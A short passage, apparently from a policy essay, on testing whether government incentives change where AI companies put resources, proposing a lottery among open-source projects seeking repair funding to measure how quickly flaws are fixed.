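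None of this proves that the incentive caused the change, because a company might have moved the resources anyway. There are too few frontier companies for a good statistical comparison, but the government could run one among the people it pays to build defences. If 400 open-source projects applied for help with repairs and the budget covered 200, officials could choose the 200 by lottery. After a year, they could compare how quickly the two groups fixed serious flaws.
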